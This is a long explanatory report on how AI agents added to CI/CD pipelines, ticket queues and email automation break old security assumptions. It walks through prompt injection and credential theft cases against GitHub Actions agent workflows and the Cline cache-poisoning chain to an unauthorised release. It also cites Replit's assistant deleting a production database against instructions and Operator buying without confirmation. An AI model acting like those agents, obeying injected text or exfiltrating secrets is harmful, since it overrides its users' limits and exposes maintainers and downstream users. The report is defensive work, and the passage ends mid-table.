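# Putting AI agents into existing automation: which old assumptions fail, and how to audit them

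## What did existing automation assume, and what changes when an agent is put into it?

Workflow automation is software that carries out a defined sequence of steps when triggered by an event, such as an email arriving, a customer filing a form or a programmer changing a line of code. Until recently, each step was carried out either by a person, who could answer for it, or by deterministic software, which follows written rules so that the same input gives the same action. Organisations are now using AI agents to carry out those steps. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task given in words by repeatedly choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes how vendors of established automation platforms have added ready-made blocks that call a language model. Customers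 use these blocks to draft replies to emails, summarise incoming messages or route them to the right member of staff.

The change affects four common kinds of automation. A CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline tests, builds and releases software when its code or discussion pages change. Email automation sorts, forwards or answers incoming messages, usually by sender or subject line. A ticket queue stores each request to a help desk or software project as a ticket, and rules give every ticket a label, an owner and a priority. Robotic process automation (RPA) uses software robots that operate business applications by fixed rules, often through the screens made for people. For example, a robot might copy invoice numbers from one window into another.

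An agent seldom replaces the whole sequence of steps. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, report on a global bank's comparison of ten agent platforms. Most of the enterprise deployments they saw fixed the order of steps in advance and gave a model only some of them. The agent therefore takes over steps designed for something else, and those steps keep their old triggers and permissions.

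The old step's safety often depended on an inherited assumption, an unwritten condition that nobody rechecked when the agent was added. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes four such assumptions in general terms: engineers can specify acceptable behaviour in advance, testing before release can confirm it, compromise is an exception, and authority passes cleanly from one party to the next. The assumptions are more concrete in a mailbox or a build script, and seven are worth separating.

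### Text that becomes an instruction

A mail filter relies on the assumption that *input is data and never a command*. It compares the characters of a message with a list, and no sentence in the message can rewrite the filter. Programmers have failed to keep data and commands separate before. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a carelessly written program passes it to the database, which runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command apart from the user's text, so the database can never run the text as a command.

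No such fix exists for an agent, because its instructions and the material it reads reach the model as one run of text, from which the model predicts what comes next. Prompt injection is text in that material that the agent treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the tool to approve it, which the model reads but the recruiter never sees. Developers can make such attacks harder by training models to favour their own instructions or by marking which parts of a prompt are data. But David C thinks these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks, so developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection as they did SQL injection.

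Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. In jailbreaking, a user talks a model into saying something that embarrasses its vendor. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as somebody else's problem.

### Permissions sized for a script

Existing automation assumed that *a step does only what its script says*, and broad permissions were tolerable while that held. A script with permission to delete a repository will not do so if it contains no delete command. *Under the hood* (2026), GitHub's account of its design for running agents in pipelines, describes the resulting defaults in GitHub Actions, the company's automation service. Everything in one run shares a single trust domain, and every process on the machine can see the tokens stored there. GitHub considers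 this a feature for deterministic automation because steps combine easily and perform well.

An agent with a command line in the same place can search configuration files, login keys and logs. An outsider who steers it by prompt injection can have it post what it finds in a public comment. An inherited credential is a token, password or login that the old step held and the agent can now use, even though it was issued with a script in mind.

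Access systems also assume that *whoever holds the login intends the action*. That is usually fair for a person, and a script carries out the intention its author wrote into it. The assumption fails for a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler on a commercial timesharing computer. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned that file's name gave it to the compiler as the place to put debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system opened the file, and the billing records were lost.

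Hardy observed that the compiler's code had been correct when its programmers wrote it and "became wrong" when the operators added the permission. With an agent, the permission stays the same and someone replaces the code that uses it. The problem is also harder to fix with an agent. Hardy's solution was to make the program present, with each request, the specific authority needed for it, so that the user's file would open only on the user's authority. David C accepts that classical confused deputies have remedies but calls language models "inherently confusable".

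A staged demonstration shows how little a valid login establishes. In *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket*, Migdal (2026) had a coding agent work on a ticket. The agent loaded a small file of reusable instructions for closing tickets. The file included an order to delete a table of insurance claims, and the agent deleted the table using database access it legitimately held. The post comes from the vendor Eve Security and recommends placing a security product between agents and the systems they use. The developer's own tool loaded the file, so the demonstration does not show how easily a stranger could plant such an order. It does show that a database account looks the same whether a person, a script or a model is using it. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) makes the general point that access control reveals little about a request's purpose, what came before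 it, or who will receive the data. In the ServiceNow impersonation flaw, even the identity was wrong, because a chatbot's login shortcut let an outsider act as someone else.

### The missing reader

The assumption that *a person reads the intake and notices oddities* rarely appears in design documents, because people do this without being told. A help-desk clerk, for example, is wary of a ticket asking for another customer's records even though no procedure says to be. Weber notes that automated workflows typically start on an event or a schedule and then run unattended. Some include checkpoints where a person inspects an intermediate result, but nobody watches between them. The unauthorised release of the coding tool Cline began with an issue title that went to an agent.

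Removing the reader also changes how far a mistake spreads. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that a failure among agents can spread faster than a person can step in, and that many copies of one agent share one flaw. The copies can therefore all make the same mistake, whereas a group of clerks would not all misread a form in the same way.

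A rule that picks one of five labels can't output anything else, so *the next step can trust the last one's output* without checking it. An agent asked for a label returns text that the outsider's words helped to shape. If the next script pastes that text into a command, the outsider can influence what the script runs, even though the agent misused no tool. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes the same gap in supercomputing centres, where attackers can steer an agent through data and tool outputs that the surrounding systems still accept as legitimate workflow input.

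### Tests that expire and errors that stay quiet

A mail rule that works on Monday will work on Friday unless somebody edits it or the mail changes. Release processes rely heavily on the assumption that a test that passed once will keep passing. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on GPT-5 the same desktop tasks ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%.

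The researchers switched off the random sampling by which a model picks its words in three smaller models. The share of tasks done right in all three runs rose for two of them and fell for the other, and for all three it remained below the single-run success rate. Cosmetic changes to the computer's environment lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of success in all three runs from 61% to 56%. Rewriting the instructions to spell out what counted as success helped more than switching off sampling, raising GPT-5's rate from 45% to 58%. Part of the instability therefore comes from ambiguity in the wording of the task. A script's author has to settle every such ambiguity in code, while someone instructing an agent can leave it open without noticing.

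The last assumption is that *errors are visible*. Scripts often stop when something goes wrong. A missing field ends the run, and an RPA robot breaks when a button moves. Operators dislike this brittleness, but it alerts them to problems. An agent may find another way round the moved button, and its wrong answers look like its right ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. In simulated customer service, the most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund, which raises no error message. An agent's stated confidence isn't a dependable way to catch such errors either. Recent models had become better at telling their successes from their failures in the customer-service tasks, but not on a broader set of assistant tasks, where some had got worse. Ali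 and colleagues note that such mistakes end up in records, other workflows and later decisions.

### The same labelling step, done twice

Suppose a software company takes requests through an open web form. Most requests are public, and those with customer details are private. A script runs on each new request. If the text contains "refund" or "invoice", the script adds the label *billing*, if the text contains "crash", it adds *bug*, and otherwise it adds *general*. The script's token can read every request, change labels, close requests and post public replies, because nobody reduced the default permissions.

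The company then replaces the script with an agent. It prompts the agent to read each new request and choose the best label, and gives it a general tool for calling the ticket system with the same token. The labels improve. Requests such as "you charged me twice", which the keyword rule would have missed, now reach the billing team.

| What an outsider could cause by filing a request | Keyword rule | Agent with the same token |
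|---|---|---|
| Wrong label on the outsider's own request | Yes, by including a keyword | Yes |
| A flood of labelled junk | Yes | Yes, with a model bill for each item |
| Wrong labels on other people's requests | No | Yes |
| Closure of other people's requests | No | Yes |
| A public reply in the company's name, in the outsider's words | No | Yes |
| Private requests copied into a public reply | No | Yes |

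"Yes" means possible, since an injection may work on one attempt and fail on the next. The middle column assumes the script has no bugs. The right-hand column assumes the agent has the general tool. If its only tool set one label on the current request, the last four rows would go back to "No".

The bottom row is an example of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Untrusted content, or untrusted input, is anything an outsider can write that reaches the workflow. If an agent has all three, an attacker can get it to fetch the private data and send it out. The keyword script also had all three, but this was harmless because no wording of a request could make the script combine them.

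Willison advises avoiding the combination, and he distrusts products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because attackers can keep rephrasing. But the trifecta describes data theft. An outsider who only wants other people's requests closed doesn't need the agent to have access to private data or a way to send data out. David C passes on a rule of thumb that covers both cases: while a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger using the web form cannot read private requests or close other people's, so the agent should not be able to either while it reads the stranger's form.

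### Failures with no attacker

Every failure in the table requires someone to write a hostile request, but other failures do not. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They do not report an outsider's involvement in either case.

Tests that expire and errors that go unreported cause trouble in ordinary use. Assuming that input is only data, or trusting the previous step's output, is dangerous mainly when someone deliberately exploits it. Broad permissions and the lack of a human reader make both kinds of failure worse. The difference matters when choosing a defence, because a filter for malicious text would not have protected Replit's database, but a login without permission to delete it would have stopped both a confused agent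 and a hijacked one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise calls for the surrounding system to block forbidden actions whatever their cause. How reliable an agent needs to be also depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable running alone.

### Are these just ordinary security faults?

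Finch (2026), in *Old Bugs, New Brains*, a post from a security firm, argues that agents have created no new class of vulnerability and have only brought back old ones, in systems that existing controls are poorly equipped to handle. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several American universities and elsewhere, gives this view much firmer support by matching each of eleven real attacks on agents to principles that security engineers have taught for decades. In all eleven, information went somewhere it should not have, and more than half involved excessive permissions. In one, the coding agent Claude Code leaked secret keys because its makers had let a network command run without human approval. The paper recommends that engineers treat the model the way operating systems treat untrusted programs, by enforcing limits from outside.

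The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also recommends handling agent risks within an organisation's existing security arrangements.

For the labelling step this view is mostly right. The token was already too broad before the agent arrived, and trimming it would have been good practice anyway, since one bad bug in the script could have exposed the same private requests. The view is weaker where an old remedy has no counterpart for agents, as with the parameterised query. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* itself concedes that traditional policies govern fixed code, such as a phone app that asks for set permissions at installation, whereas an agent's needs change with every task, and that turning a task's wording into limits a computer can enforce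 remains a research problem. Some failures are also not security faults in the usual sense, such as when an agent passes a test on Monday and fails it on Friday with nobody attacking it.

Both camps could accept David C's conclusion that a language model may be a poor fit for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The company with the web form could keep its keyword rule and put up with some wrong labels.

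## How can a stranger's text take control of a software build pipeline?

GitHub is a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each project has a repository, and anyone with an account can contribute to a public one. They can open an issue (a report or request with a title and a body), comment on an existing issue, or propose a code change, called a pull request. Projects depend on contributions from strangers. But with GitHub Actions, a stranger's post can also start programs on a machine that holds the project's credentials.

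### What a run of GitHub Actions holds

A GitHub Actions workflow is a file in the repository that lists jobs and the events that start them. An event may be a new issue, a comment, a pull request, a scheduled time or the end of another workflow. When one occurs, GitHub starts each job on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine, though some projects supply their own runners. A job is a series of steps. Each step either runs shell commands (instructions to the operating system) written by the project's maintainers, or calls an action, a reusable package that often comes from someone else.

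Before each job, GitHub issues a token that lets the job act on the repository. The token expires when the job finishes, and on GitHub's own runners it lasts six hours at most, according to GitHub's documentation. This expiry gives little protection against an attack during the job. Depending on the workflow, a runner may also receive cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages, and keys for outside services (Microsoft, 2026). Workflows commonly pass these secrets to programs as environment variables, named values that a program can read while it runs.

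A workflow's permissions depend on the event that starts it. GitHub Security Lab, the company's security research team, explains that a workflow started by an ordinary pull request gets read-only permissions and no secrets. These limits make sense because the workflow often runs the stranger's code to test it. Other events, including new issues and comments, come with different permissions, so opening an issue can start a job with more authority than proposing code does, even though an issue is only text. Maintainers can also choose a pull-request trigger, `pull_request_target`, that gives the job access to secrets, but GitHub advises against using it.

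The job also receives a record of the event, and outsiders write parts of it. GitHub's *Script injections* lists fields that workflow authors should distrust, including titles, bodies, labels, commit messages, email addresses and branch names. Email addresses and branch names are easy to overlook because they look like technical identifiers, but the rules for both allow enough punctuation to include a command.

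### Script injection

A workflow's author uses one of these fields by writing a placeholder, which GitHub replaces with the field's text before the shell starts. In GitHub's example, a short script checks whether a pull request's title begins with a certain word. After the replacement, the title is part of the script, so if it contains a quotation mark in the right place, the shell treats the mark as the end of the title and runs the rest as a command. This is called script injection, and it is the same mistake as SQL injection, except that the commands run on a build machine instead of a database.

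The usual fix is to put the outsider's text in an environment variable and have the script read the variable, as GitHub recommends in the documentation for its code scanner, CodeQL. The script is then complete before it reads the text, so the shell treats a quotation mark in a title as an ordinary character. Parameterised queries protect databases in the same way.

Projects still make the mistake. In December 2025, adnanthekhan's *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* reported a "textbook" injection in a minor repository related to Angular, Google's framework for building websites. The repository held nothing of value, but the researcher found a route from it to Angular's main repository. Google has since fixed the flaw.

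A few months later, an attacker searched for weak workflows across many repositories. Datadog, a monitoring company that was one of the targets, counted 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments from an account called hackerbot-claw across nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March 2026. Datadog Security Labs cites the security firm StepSecurity's finding that the attacker ran code in more than half of the targeted repositories. StepSecurity also found that the attacker tried six times in 18 hours to exploit one very popular repository and succeeded on the last two attempts. A routine quality check there compiled and ran a program from the pull request, which let the attacker steal a token that could be used to change the project's code. This differs from script injection, in which a workflow runs a stranger's text as commands, but both attacks rely on outside input that nobody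 checked. The account claimed to be an AI agent, but the quality check it exploited was ordinary automation.

In November 2026 the developer blog rulestack reported that the security firm Radware had found 83 issues, pull requests and comments containing commands hidden in HTML, aimed at the pipelines of 61 repositories. A person viewing the page on GitHub doesn't see the hidden commands, but a workflow receives the raw text, which includes them. If the workflow pastes that text into a shell script, the attack doesn't need an agent. These were attempts, and the count doesn't show how many worked.

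### Why the usual repair fails for an agent

The environment variable works because the shell can handle the title without interpreting it. An agent has to interpret the issue to do its job, so passing it the text intact also passes on any instructions in the text.

*PromptPwnd*, Daelman's December 2025 post for the security firm Aikido, demonstrated this with a workflow from Google's repository for Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent. The workflow used an agent to triage new issues. It followed the standard advice by putting each issue's title and body into environment variables, but then inserted those variables into the agent's prompt. Daelman notes that the environment variables prevent command injection but not prompt injection.

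The agent could run only four commands, which let it print text and view, comment on and edit issues. It also had access to a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a repository token with write permission. Aikido filed an issue that complained of a broken login button and continued with text laid out as extra instructions from the project. The agent followed them and rewrote the issue to include the Gemini key and the repository token. In a public repository, anyone could then have copied them. An agent that can edit public issues can therefore publish secrets, even though all four commands look reasonable for triaging issues.

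Aikido ran this test on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. The post calls this the first confirmed real-world demonstration that prompt injection can compromise a pipeline, although Aikido staged the attack to test a real workflow. Aikido also reports that at least five Fortune 500 companies, which it doesn't name, had the same weakness, but that only some of the workflows had a confirmed path to exploitation. Aikido sells a scanner that looks for this pattern, though it has released its detection rules for anyone to use.

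The post lists three other products that are at risk under certain settings: Anthropic's Claude Code Action, OpenAI's Codex action and GitHub's AI Inference. AI Inference mostly just returns a model's answer, but it becomes dangerous when a maintainer switches on an option that lets the model operate GitHub with a privileged token.

Leaving the outsider's text out of the prompt and giving the agent only the issue's number doesn't help much, because the agent then fetches the text itself. Daelman reports that Claude Code Action, when open to all users, almost always leaked a privileged token in Aikido's tests, even when the agent had fetched the text with its own tools.

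### Two flows through one issue labeller

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, define the fault generally: text from a user with few privileges enters a prompt, or some other input that an agent reads, and then influences the agent or a later step under the workflow's authority. An ordinary English sentence can be enough, whereas script injection requires text that the shell will accept as a command.

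The researchers separate two ways this can happen. In a Prompt-to-Agent flow, untrusted input reaches an agent's prompt and steers its tools. In a Prompt-to-Script flow, untrusted input shapes an agent's output, which a later script then trusts. They trace both through a simplified version of a workflow from openai/codex, the repository for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The workflow puts labels on new issues:

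1. Someone opens an issue, and this event starts the workflow.
2. The first job calls OpenAI's Codex action. One of the action's settings lists the users who may start it, and the workflow sets this to everyone.
3. GitHub fills in the prompt. It asks the agent to choose labels for the issue, gives the title and body, and requests the answer as a list in JSON, a standard format for structured data.
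4. The agent does its work and writes a final message, which the workflow saves as the job's output.
5. A second job, which has no agent, takes the labels from that output and runs a GitHub command to add each one to the issue.

The Prompt-to-Agent flow is in steps 3 and 4. The stranger's title and body are in the same prompt as the maintainers' instructions, and if the agent takes them for instructions too, the stranger can influence how it uses any of its tools. How bad this is depends on the tools and on what the runner holds. By default, the Codex action also removes the agent's administrator rights on the runner. Daelman considers a Codex workflow vulnerable only if its maintainers have loosened both this protection and the user list. Wang and colleagues' example shows the open user list, which lets a stranger influence the agent but may not be enough to steal a key.

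The Prompt-to-Script flow is in steps 4 and 5, and it doesn't require the agent to misuse a tool. The stranger only has to get the agent to answer with certain labels, which the script in the second job then applies using its own permissions. The harm in this workflow is small because the script only adds labels, and it takes the issue's number from GitHub's record of the event, so the agent's answer can't redirect it to someone else's issue. The script also reads the labels from an environment variable, so the shell won't run a label as a command.

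The same flow is more dangerous when more depends on the agent's answer. If another workflow releases any change labeled *approved*, a stranger who can choose the label can choose what the project releases. The project would also have script injection again if the second job pasted that answer directly into a shell command.

The two flows need different fixes. Removing the agent's tools stops the Prompt-to-Agent flow, but the model can still return an answer that a script should not trust. Checking the answer against a list of permitted labels stops the Prompt-to-Script flow in this example, but that check would come too late if the agent had already posted a key in a comment.

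Wang and colleagues name four properties that decide whether an action can take part in either flow: what the agent can do, whether workflow authors can add text to its prompt, who may start it, and whether later steps can read its output. None of these is a vulnerability by itself. Who may start the agent seems the easiest to control, since a stranger who cannot start it cannot send it a prompt.

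### Who may start the agent

By default, neither Claude Code Action nor the Codex action runs for users without write access to the repository. But many of the issues a project needs to triage come from those users, so both products have a setting that lets anyone trigger them. Anthropic's documentation warns that its setting is risky and should be used only in workflows with very limited permissions, such as those that label issues.

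In June, security researcher RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security explained in *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026) that a stranger could get past Anthropic's default check even with that setting off. The check let through every GitHub App, a kind of software account that acts on GitHub with its own token. Anyone can create an app, and an app can open an issue in any public repository, even one where nobody has installed it. The check had inherited the assumption that a bot must be one of the project's own, which seems reasonable if the repository's administrators install the apps.

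RyotaK described how an attacker could exploit a triage workflow in Anthropic's Claude Code repository. The workflow's prompt contained only the repository's name and the issue number, and the agent fetched the rest. A crafted issue could lead the agent to read its environment variables and copy them into the issue. These variables included credentials that a job uses to prove to outside services which workflow it belongs to. An attacker could use them to request a much more powerful token from Anthropic's server, which could change the repository's code and workflows. The Claude Code Action repository had a similar workflow, so the attacker could have altered the action and reached the projects that use it.

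The attack worked only on public repositories with a workflow that started the agent automatically. Workflows that waited for someone to mention Claude also checked that the user was human. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by refusing apps by default.

On 17 January RyotaK reported a second problem, which required no trick with apps. Anthropic's example triage workflow, which many projects had copied, accepted issues from anyone. It could edit issues but not code, as the documentation advised. RyotaK showed how an attacker could use that permission to gain write access to the code. The attacker first opens an issue that gets the triage agent to reveal its token in the run's summary, which anyone can read. When a maintainer later opens an issue asking Claude for help, the attacker uses the stolen token to edit it before the agent reads it.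 The maintainer's issue starts a second workflow, which can obtain write access to the code. This workflow confirms that a maintainer opened the issue, then acts on the attacker's text.

Anthropic turned off the public summary by default and made the agent ignore anything edited after the workflow started. It also limited the GitHub commands the agent could use and removed secrets from the environment of programs the agent launched. The fixes took several rounds between February and April because researchers kept finding ways around them. Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 for severity and paid RyotaK $4,800 in total. RyotaK, who has reported about 50 other ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system, lists the flaws as fixed in version 1.0.94 but still advises against opening the agent to everyone.

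### Keeping secrets from the agent

If strangers' text will reach the agent, a vendor can try to keep credentials out of the agent's reach. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published attacks that extracted credentials from three products. Only GitHub's Copilot Agent had such defences, while Anthropic's and Google's products relied on the model and its prompt to resist. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University assisted Guan. He called the method "Comment and Control", after the "command and control" servers from which attackers direct hijacked computers. His method needs no such server because the instructions arrive in one GitHub post and the stolen credentials leave in another.

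ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account, including the vendors' replies.

| Product | Where the outsider's text was | Where the credentials came out | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Title of a pull request | A comment on the pull request, and the run's log | Rated it 9.4 out of 10, blocked one command, added security advice to the documentation, paid $100 |
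| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | An issue and its comments | A public comment on the issue | Accepted the report, paid $1,337 |
| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | A hidden part of an issue | A file in a new pull request | Closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it and paid $500 |

By default, GitHub withholds secrets from a pull request that comes from an outsider's copy of the repository, so a stranger's attack on Claude's reviewer works only where the maintainers have changed that default. Copilot Agent, GitHub's coding agent, starts when someone assigns it an issue, so the attacker needs a maintainer to do that. The maintainer sees only a harmless request, because the attacker's instructions are in an HTML comment that the page doesn't display. Guan describes demonstrations and names no victims.

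Copilot had the most protection. GitHub filtered sensitive variables out of the environment where the agent ran commands, scanned its changes for secrets before publishing them, and limited its network connections with a firewall. Guan got four credentials past all three protections through a pull request, which is how Copilot normally delivers its work. GitHub replied that the exposure was a "previously identified architectural limitation" and that the company was looking for ways to restrict it further.

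Anthropic replied that its reviewer "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan thinks blocking a single command achieves little when others reveal the same information, and recommends listing the few tools an agent may use and refusing the rest. Both companies in effect leave it to the maintainer to decide what the agent may safely read. That is fair when the documentation states the limit clearly, but harder to defend when the maintainer has copied the unsafe setting from the vendor's own example, as in RyotaK's second report.

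Guan describes the work as the first public demonstration of one prompt injection pattern across several vendors' agents. Aikido had named products from four vendors in December, but it published details only of the attack on Google's.

Microsoft found another gap soon afterwards. By then Claude Code Action could remove secrets from the environment of the commands it ran, and did so automatically in workflows open to users without write access. But its file-reading tool ran inside the main program, where the secrets remained, including the project's Anthropic key, which the agent needs to call the model. In a laboratory set-up, Microsoft's researchers used an injected prompt to make the agent read and reveal the key. They reported this on 29 April 2026, and on 5 May Anthropic blocked the tool from reading the system files involved.

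### Attempts against live repositories

Microsoft had started that research after noticing prompt injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. One attempt targeted a copy of a large documentation project, where an agent handled new issues. The agent could search the project's files, read them, and open a pull request with changes. An issue presented as a request for "diagnostic telemetry" gave it a series of steps. Following them, the agent added hidden code to a documentation page and opened a pull request. If a maintainer or an automatic process had accepted it, the page would have stolen login tokens from people who visited the site.

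The stranger had no permission to change the project's files, but got an agent with that permission to make the change. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test instructions before trying them elsewhere. The injection succeeded, but Microsoft does not report any harm to visitors.

RyotaK reports no attacks that used the flaw involving GitHub Apps, which Anthropic fixed within days. But attackers had exploited variants of the open-setting misconfiguration before RyotaK's post appeared in June. According to the post, someone used a similar mistake in the workflows of the coding tool Cline on 17 February 2026.

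## How did one issue title lead to an unauthorised software release?

Cline is an open-source coding agent that programmers run in their editor or from a command line. Its makers distribute the command-line version through npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. An intruder published an unauthorised version there, in an attack that RyotaK dates to 17 February 2026. About three weeks earlier, someone had attacked Cline's issue workflow through the title of a GitHub issue.

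Adnan Khan described the route from the issue title to the unauthorised release in *Clinejection* (2026). It depended on five weaknesses, and fixing any one of them would have blocked it. Two came from how Cline had set up an AI agent. The other three were ordinary faults in how Cline built and published its software.

### An agent that any GitHub user could start

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that ran Claude Code on each new issue so that an agent could give the first reply. They configured it so that any GitHub user could trigger it, and the workflow copied the issue's title into the agent's prompt. This design relied on an old assumption that a title is only something to read. The assumption was safe when a maintainer read the titles, because a maintainer could ignore an odd one.

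Snyk, a security company that has a partnership with Cline, advises against putting such text in a prompt (*How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack*, 2026). That wouldn't have been enough here, because the agent could still have fetched the issue on its own. Keeping strangers from using the agent would have stopped the attack, but it would have defeated much of the agent's purpose.

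The agent's tools were easier to change. It could run shell commands and edit files, but needed neither to sort issues. In Khan's test, the title was written to look like an error message, with an instruction to install a helper package. An npm package can include a script that runs automatically during installation, so the attacker's code ran before the agent could inspect it. The package's address also looked like Cline's own, because GitHub makes changes in someone's copy of a repository reachable through the original's address. Khan tried this on a copy of Cline's repository, and the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, installed the package every time.

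Cline had assumed that its maintainers decide which commands run in a job on the project's main branch, which is true of a script but not of an agent with a shell. Khan recommended limiting the agent to reading files and running a few necessary GitHub commands. This restriction would have stopped the attack at this point.

Cline had sensibly restricted what the workflow's GitHub token could do, and the only secret directly exposed was the key for calling Anthropic's model. Someone reviewing the token's permissions would have found little wrong, but the job could also write to the build cache.

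### From the triage job to the release job

GitHub Actions can keep files from one run and reuse them in the next, which saves downloading a project's outside packages every time. Any workflow running on the main branch can read and write that branch's cache, even if its author never set up caching. Cache poisoning means storing altered files there for a later job to load. In Cline's case it would work as follows:

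1. The attacker's code, running in the triage job, looks for a way to replace the genuine files. It can't overwrite them, because GitHub doesn't allow changes to an existing cache entry, and the job lacks permission to delete one.
2. The code fills the cache with junk instead. Once a repository passes its limit, normally 10 GB, GitHub discards the entries that no job has used for longest, including the genuine ones.
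3. The code saves altered files under the names that have become free. These names are predictable, because the workflow builds them from the operating system and a fingerprint of the project's public list of packages.
4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the job that publishes Cline's nightly test version starts and loads the altered files. The attacker's code now runs in a job that holds publishing tokens.

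According to a comment in the nightly workflow, it was meant to reuse the stored packages only if the package list matched exactly. But the check used a fingerprint of the list, not of the stored files, so the altered files passed.

The attack had also become easier a month before Cline added its agent. Until 20 November 2025, GitHub cleared oversized caches only once every 24 hours, so an attacker had to wait for the genuine entries to disappear. GitHub then began clearing them immediately, which let an attacker finish the first three steps in a single run, within minutes.

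In *6th March 2026*, a short summary of the case, Willison (2026) says that the triage and nightly workflows used the same cache key. According to Khan, the attack would work even if the triage workflow didn't use caching. A search for the same fault elsewhere could therefore miss the workflow an attacker would use if it covers only workflows that set up caching.

The shared cache was based on the assumption that everything running on the main branch is equally trustworthy. That was reasonable while maintainers had approved all the code that ran there. The fix was to stop the nightly job from loading cached files, which makes the build slower. Cline's production release job already worked without cached files.

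In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) describe a chain similar to the one in the Cline case. It starts with the issue labeller in OpenAI's Codex repository and uses cache poisoning to work towards compromising the Codex npm package.

### Test and production releases shared tokens

The nightly jobs used three publishing tokens, one each for npm, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. The last two are stores for code editor extensions. Any of these tokens could publish software to ordinary users, though a maintainer might assume that a nightly token can publish only nightly versions. Both stores issue tokens per publisher rather than per extension, and Cline published its test and production extensions under one identity. npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline used the same package for both kinds of release.

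This did little harm while only the nightly scripts used the tokens, because those scripts published only test versions. Cline also told Khan that production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but that approval was a step in Cline's own process, and someone with a stolen token could skip it by publishing directly. Khan recommended a separate package name and publishing account for nightly versions. A thief could then have reached only people who had chosen to install test versions.

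### The token that survived the fix

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He tried three more times by 7 February and received only a ticket number. Cline later called its response time "unacceptable". If the company had switched off the triage workflow after the first report, it would have closed this route almost four weeks before the first known attack.

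Khan published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, according to Snyk, Cline had removed the triage workflow and stopped its publishing jobs from using the cache. It also began replacing its tokens. The next day Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold npm and OpenVSX credentials that still worked, and he forwarded the information to Cline. Cline replied on 11 February that it had replaced all the publishing tokens and that the old ones no longer worked.

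After the unauthorised release, Cline told Khan that it had deleted the wrong npm token on 9 February and left the exposed one active. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, a security vendor's retelling, dates the discovery of the mistake to 11 February. Cline's letters contradict that date, because on 11 February the company was still assuring Khan that the replacement was complete.

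Cline had assumed that issuing a new token revokes the old one. A forgotten token is a small risk if nobody outside has a copy, but here someone had written to say they had one. Testing the old token after replacing it would have revealed the error.

Turning off token-based publishing on npm would have blocked the release even with the stolen token still active. npm also offers trusted publishing, in which a project's pipeline proves its identity with a short-lived credential, so the project doesn't need to store a token. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, written for the security firm Endor Labs, infers from the package's public records that Cline had set up trusted publishing but left token-based publishing on.

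Accounts differ on when Cline adopted trusted publishing. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), a StepSecurity post, says that all earlier legitimate releases had used it. The official advisory, in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), describes the change as part of Cline's response to the incident. Either way, npm still accepted the old token on 17 February.

### What Khan showed and what the intruder did

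Khan tested only the start of the chain, using a copy of the repository. He inferred the rest from Cline's published workflows and his experience with the same cache technique elsewhere. The evidence about the intruder comes mainly from public records and Cline's letters. For *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), Michael Bargury used an AI investigation tool to search an archive of GitHub activity.

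| Step | What Khan showed | What is known about the intruder |
|---|---|---|
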